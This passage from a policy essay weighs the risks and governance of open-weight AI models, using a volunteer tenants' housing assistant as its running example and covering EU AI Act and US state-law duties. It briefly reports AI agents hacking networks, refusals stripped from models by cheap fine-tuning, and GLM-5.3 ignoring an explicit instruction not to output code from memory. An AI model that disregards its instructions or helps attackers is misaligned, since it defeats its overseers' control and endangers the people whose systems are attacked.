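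Lists of major incidents don't settle the matter either. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent disasters, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and a breach at the password manager 1Password. It doesn't show which models the attackers used, if any, and some of the disasters came from botched upgrades.

The main answer to Lambert is that private use is very hard to observe. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could run teams of AI agents that break into networks with only occasional supervision. He cites two cases of AI-assisted hacking that Anthropic could document in detail because the attackers had used its hosted service. If they had run an open model themselves, no provider would have had records.

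It can be hard for the victim of an attack to identify the model behind it. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company didn't know whose they were until OpenAI came forward. If the agents had been running on downloaded weights, they might never have been identified.

The lack of confirmed attacks that Lambert points to is decent evidence against a large wave of attacks, but it can't rule out a handful. Suppose investigators publicly link one in ten serious attacks to the model used. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in five serious attacks by October 6, there would be a 59% chance that none had been publicly linked to it (0.9⁵). With fifty attacks, the chance would be only 0.5%. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and a lower one would make the lack of confirmed attacks even weaker evidence.

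There had also been little time for evidence to emerge. Criminals need to learn how to use a new tool, victims may take months to notice a break-in, and investigators take longer still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

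### Would restrictions move misuse elsewhere?

Some critics argue that restricting open models would make misuse harder to observe without reducing it much. Gomes (2026) makes this argument in the most detail in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that if governments offer no supervised alternative, restrictions would lead people to get models through informal channels, make countries without their own computing power more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and push some users to providers outside Western regulation.

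Most of his evidence is about computer chips and workplaces. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but restrictions may still reduce total use. Smugglers can move some chips while many other buyers give up. The employees in the survey were using public AI tools for work and may behave very differently from criminals. The argument that restrictions fail is stronger for files than for chips, because anyone can copy a file at almost no cost. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each model without refusals an average of 2.4 times, so copies survive when someone deletes the original.

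Gomes also points out that closed models can lose their refusals. Earlier researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. So a closed model isn't a perfectly safe baseline. But its provider can check the examples people upload and close their accounts, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models for about 18 days. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that the restrictions left the same hacking abilities available elsewhere and took away the government's chance to watch people use them. This is a fair criticism of restricting a hosted model while similar ones are available to download. But it also implies that monitoring is valuable, which is a reason to worry about open models.

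An article on Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that people will run models at the level of Mythos 5 on their own computers, and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. That advice is sensible whatever happens to open models. But even if the battle is unwinnable in the long run, delay has some value, because the gap of 4 to 7 months in AISI's figures gives defenders time to fix flaws.

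Restrictions would also take useful tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after hosted models blocked its requests. The opinion piece *when guardrails go wrong*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats this as a clear example of open models helping defence. It is only one case, and companies with trusted access to hosted models may not need an open one. Small organisations and volunteer programmers are less likely to get that access, so a cheap model they can run themselves could be worth much more to them.

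Gomes prefers to keep weights open and put controls into the hardware, so that a chip could report what it is running or limit unapproved work. Such chips could detect large operations that a rule about downloads would miss. But people already own millions of processors without these controls, and a system that records what everyone computes would threaten the privacy that draws many community groups to open models.

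On the evidence so far, GLM-5.3 probably added some risk of serious cyberattacks, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much. Apertus 8B is far smaller and its developers didn't train it to hack, so these results don't suggest that a housing assistant built on it adds much to that risk.

### Harm that nobody intended

The tenants' association is much more likely to harm someone by accident than on purpose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk, and assessing them requires different evidence. Tests of hacking ability and counts of malicious applications don't measure how often a well-meant assistant gives bad advice. Removing a model's refusals also has little to do with accidental harm, because a member who asks about withholding rent isn't making a harmful request.

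GLM-5.3 shows how a capable model can be unreliable in ordinary work. Irregular explicitly told it not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did and used that code to reach correct answers. A test that checked only the answers would have missed the problem. Pogorelec quotes Irregular's advice that organisations test how well a model follows restrictions before giving it more access. For the housing assistant, this means checking that it quotes the statute it was given, even when its answer is right.

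Marginal risk also applies to accidents, where the baseline matters even more. Suppose the assistant gives seriously wrong advice on 5 of the 500 questions it gets each month. If members would otherwise have asked a hosted chatbot that makes 3 such mistakes, the assistant adds 2. If they would otherwise have had no advice, and 10 of them would have missed a deadline or signed something they shouldn't have, the assistant reduces the total number of mistakes by 5.

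These numbers are invented, but the association could collect real ones. Liip's test gives some reason to expect fewer mistakes from a hosted model, since GPT-5.6 Luna stuck to the retrieved documents more closely than Apertus did. The lawyer can run the same 200 questions through a hosted model and count the serious errors in both sets of answers. After each answer, the volunteers can ask members where they would have gone for help without the assistant. If most name a hosted chatbot, the association has to show that its assistant is at least as accurate, or that the added privacy is worth the extra mistakes. If most say they would have asked nobody, even an imperfect assistant may prevent more harm than it causes, as long as it sends the hardest cases to the advice desk.

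## Who is responsible when such an application does harm?

Suppose the member with the broken heating follows the assistant's advice to stop paying rent altogether, and a court lets her landlord evict her. Several parties contributed to that advice. The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus, Hugging Face hosted the model file, and volunteers wrote and run the assistant. In other projects, someone else may have fine-tuned the model, or one group may run code that another group wrote.

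The table assumes that the association is in Berlin, so EU law applies.

| Party | What it could have done about the bad advice | Main legal duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to stick to the documents it receives; publish its known weaknesses | Copyright policy and a summary of the training data; much more for the most powerful models |
| Person who fine-tunes or compresses the model | Test whether it still follows instructions | Usually none under the AI Act |
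| Hub | Very little, since the file itself is harmless | Act on illegal uploads it knows about |
| Application author | Test the assistant with a lawyer's questions; send urgent cases to a person | Tell people they are using an AI system |
| Operator | Keep the leaflets current, follow up complaints, switch the assistant off | Reasonable care towards members; data protection |
| User | Read the quoted passage or phone the advice desk | None under the AI Act for personal use |

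The association wrote and ran the application, so it could have prevented the most harm. Its audit record may show whether the leaflet was out of date. If it was, Apertus's developers had no part in the mistake. They contributed if Apertus ignored a correct passage, but the volunteers had reason to expect such errors, because in Liip's earlier test the larger Apertus model strayed from its documents more often than a hosted model did.

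### Who would compensate the member

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates developers and operators but doesn't give the member a right to damages. She would have to rely on national contract and negligence law. If her membership fee covers advice, her most obvious claim is against the association.

A Canadian case shows how a court might treat the operator. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. It also found that the passenger had no reason to check the chatbot's answer against another page on the same website. The ruling doesn't bind a German court, and it concerned an airline rather than a volunteer group, but few courts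 are likely to accept that nobody is responsible for a chatbot.

The member would have more trouble suing the developers of Apertus. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not the loss of a tenancy.

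### The AI Act's rules for open models

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as Apertus, from AI systems, such as the assistant built on it. Most duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model or system and puts it on the market under their own name.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A common estimate is

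training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Apertus 1.5 8B was trained on about 19 trillion tokens over two rounds, which gives roughly 9 × 10²³ operations. That is well over the threshold, so the model's Swiss developers have duties in the EU.

Providers normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to people who build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. Providers of open models can be exempt from all three duties, but only if the licence lets people access, use, change and share the model, and they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

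The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. By the same estimate, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 7 × 10²⁴, not far below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, however open the licence is.

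A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use also rules out the exemption, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains. So does making money from the model, which includes collecting personal data in return for access unless the data is used only for security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Apertus's download page asks for an email address and username, so its developers should be able to show that they use these only for security.

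Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, criticises the Act for not clearly defining an open-source model. The conditions for its open-source exemption don't include releasing the training code or detailed information about the data, both of which the Open Source Initiative requires. Kazeeva expects this to encourage models that are open in name only. Under the exemption, a developer that publishes little beyond the weights doesn't have to give volunteers the documentation that a closed competitor must supply.

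### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, people who fine-tune a model take on its developer's duties only if the new training takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Fine-tuning Apertus 1.5 8B on 10 million tokens of housing law would take the association about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold, one third of the original compute, is about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than 600,000 times as many. The 4 trillion tokens that turned the first Apertus 8B into version 1.5 were about 26% of the original training, so another organisation could have done even that work without crossing the threshold.

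If the developer has not published how much computing power it used, the limit is one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For a 31-billion-parameter model such as Gemma 4, the lower limit is about 180 billion tokens, still far beyond a volunteer project. Anyone who crossed it would only have to document their own changes and new training data.

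The compute criterion protects community projects well, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so someone who does this and publishes the result would normally not become a provider. A regulator might argue that removing the refusals had changed the model's risks enough to matter, but couldn't use the compute figure to support that argument. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

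An application builder can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that this happens when a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded use in the EU and someone builds the model into a product for that market. Llama 4's licence comes close to such an exclusion, which is one more reason for a European project to choose another model.

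### How the Act applies to the housing assistant

The Act has a separate exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but it doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited systems or those that fall under the Act's transparency rules. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that these exceptions include systems that interact directly with people, so publishing its code doesn't exempt the assistant from the Act.

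The remaining duties are light. The association must tell members that they are talking to an AI system, which a sentence above the chat window can do. The transparency rules also require providers of text-generating systems to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The member has no duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

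The assistant probably isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. The assistant gives tenants information but doesn't decide whether anyone gets a home, and courts don't use it to reach judgments.

If a city copied the volunteers' code and used it to decide who qualifies for housing benefit, it would have changed the system's purpose and would become the provider of a high-risk system. The amended law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, would then require the volunteers, as the original provider, to help with documentation, known faults and access for testing. They would be exempt if they had clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The volunteers should state this restriction on the project's main page now.

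People who publish open components, such as a search program, have even fewer duties. A supplier to a high-risk system normally needs a written agreement with the system's provider, but open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 89* still encourages developers of these components to document their work.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 because, among other reasons, technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, and the Commission's pages give these dates:

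| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First bans, including social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of the model rules, including fines; most transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on apps that create sexual images of people without consent; marking of generated content by systems already on the market |
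| August 2, 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The European Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). So far it has concentrated on large companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

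### US state laws for the largest developers

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most powerful models at a given time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reports in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

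None of these laws would apply to a tenants' association in Chicago or Los Angeles. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California uses the same figure for its main duties. It also counts a model as frontier only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about 100 times the estimate for Apertus 1.5 8B. A group that fine-tunes or runs someone else's model hasn't done that training itself.

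The laws also address a different kind of harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An eviction caused by bad advice would not qualify, even if the developer were OpenAI. An American tenant would have to rely on ordinary negligence and consumer law, much like the member in Berlin.

### Government positions on open models

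In a July 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA advised the federal government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It thought there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, but wanted the government to be ready to act if that changed. The report's chapter *Public Safety* notes that people who adapt a model for one purpose can add more precise safeguards than its original developer. For example, the maker of a therapy chatbot can filter harmful mental-health content that the developer of a general-purpose model might never have considered.

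NTIA's advice is now mainly of historical interest. It wrote that no model of the time gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could find online, and that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. It could not have considered a model like GLM-5.3. Its argument for monitoring still holds, but the government was supposed to use monitoring to learn when to do more.

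On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (November 2026), their main recommendations are to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years.

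These recommendations are not law. A legal-aid group with a federal contract should still consider carefully whether to build on Qwen, because it might have to replace the model and repeat all its tests. Switching to an American model would not prevent wrong housing advice, since American models make mistakes too.

China may also limit the supply of open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already published as open source or in papers, and offers simplified licensing for future open-source exports. ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

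Groups that have already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it. If the developer needs a licence, the next version might arrive late or not at all, and the government can refuse even under a simplified procedure. An association that relies on Chinese updates should test a replacement from outside China.

### Hugging Face as a point of control

Hugging Face can make a harmful model much harder to find by removing it. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

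Hugging Face doesn't seem to apply this rule consistently. In early October 2026, it removed an altered model whose uploader advertised it for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found in November that the same uploader still offered similar models, and that other accounts openly advertised theirs for cyberattacks. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that model.

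In July, the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Deleting all these models would be simple, but it would also affect researchers and people who find ordinary refusals excessive. The policy depends on what a model is designed for, and a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for crime. But an uploader who advertises a model for attacks has made its purpose fairly clear. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everyone a finished copy.

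The hub has more control over applications that run on its own servers than over files people download. In July 2026, a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman when plainly asked. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) says that only 3% of the tools the watchdog studied had any moderation. These figures don't apply to text assistants, but they show how little a hub may check before harm becomes public. The EU's December ban now covers such image tools, and an open-source licence doesn't exempt them.

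EU law generally doesn't make a host liable for illegal uploads it doesn't know about, but the host has to act once it knows, so reports are important. Bad advice from one housing assistant therefore gives the hub no legal reason to remove Apertus.

Removal can also come too late to protect people who have already downloaded a model. After Hugging Face blocked five malicious models in November, Dobler (2026) urged readers of *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* to check which models were already on their computers. A hub could notify everyone who had downloaded a blocked file while logged in, but it would have to keep a record of who downloads what.

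Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face would give these decisions to a company with a large stake in the outcome. Huang describes Nvidia as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Nvidia would therefore set the rules for its own uploads and those of its competitors, and stricter removal rules could reduce demand for its chips.

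Huang writes that Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation on the site, but doesn't explain who will decide what to remove. A public list of removals, with reasons and a right of appeal, would let outsiders check whether Nvidia treats its own models and its competitors' models the same way. It would also answer the question that Hugging Face left open in November.

### Enforcement of licence restrictions

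Courts have enforced open-source software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court ruled that a developer of free model-train software could use copyright law against a company that ignored his licence's conditions. But those conditions concerned credit and the labelling of changes, not what people did with the software.

There is no well-known case of a court punishing someone for using an open-weight model in a way its licence forbids. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence. They conclude that such terms are often hard to enforce, and that a developer's technical choices matter more than its legal ones.

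Even a developer that identifies an offender has to sue in a country where a judgment would have some effect. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a machine produced the numbers. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on a contract, which someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to.

Licences work better against organisations with a name and a reputation. Meta's terms probably do keep many European companies from building on Llama 4.

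### Duties on operators or on developers

The operator of an application knows what it is for and who uses it. Apertus's developers could not have checked the association's leaflet on heating, but the volunteers could have corrected it in an afternoon. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions. Hugging Face has an interest in that view, which moves responsibility away from the models the company hosts. But the housing assistant supports Ghosh's point, because most of its likely faults are in the documents, the search and the prompt.

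Duties on operators have two weaknesses. A criminal who runs a model privately will ignore them, and honest volunteers can't inspect a model's eight billion parameters for a backdoor or find out what a developer left out of its documentation.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to do more before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. They propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access for models whose developers have shown that the risks are manageable. At present, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

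Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would be unlikely to stop malicious people from getting similar models elsewhere. This is a serious problem for any national rule, although Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that Chinese developers also respond to safety concerns. Universities might also stop publishing models if they had to pay for every mistake in every application built on them.

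Responsibility should depend on the kind of harm. The developer should bear the main duty where a model could help people attack computer systems or make weapons, because the operators most likely to cause such harm won't cooperate. For bad advice, privacy breaches and missed emergencies, the main duty should fall on the operator, in proportion to its size and to what is at stake for users. The EU's rules match this division fairly closely. Their clearest gap concerns people who remove a model's refusals and publish the result. The hub hosting the modified model is best placed to deal with this because it can act before the copy spreads.

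To prepare for its share of the responsibility, the association should name one person who can switch the assistant off, ask its insurer whether its policy covers advice from software, and have its lawyer review how the assistant handles rent and court deadlines. German law lets associations advise their members on legal matters only if a qualified person is involved or guides them, so the lawyer should also check whether the assistant's answers count as legal advice. For a question as risky as whether to stop paying rent, the safest design is for the assistant to quote the law and book an appointment at the advice desk.
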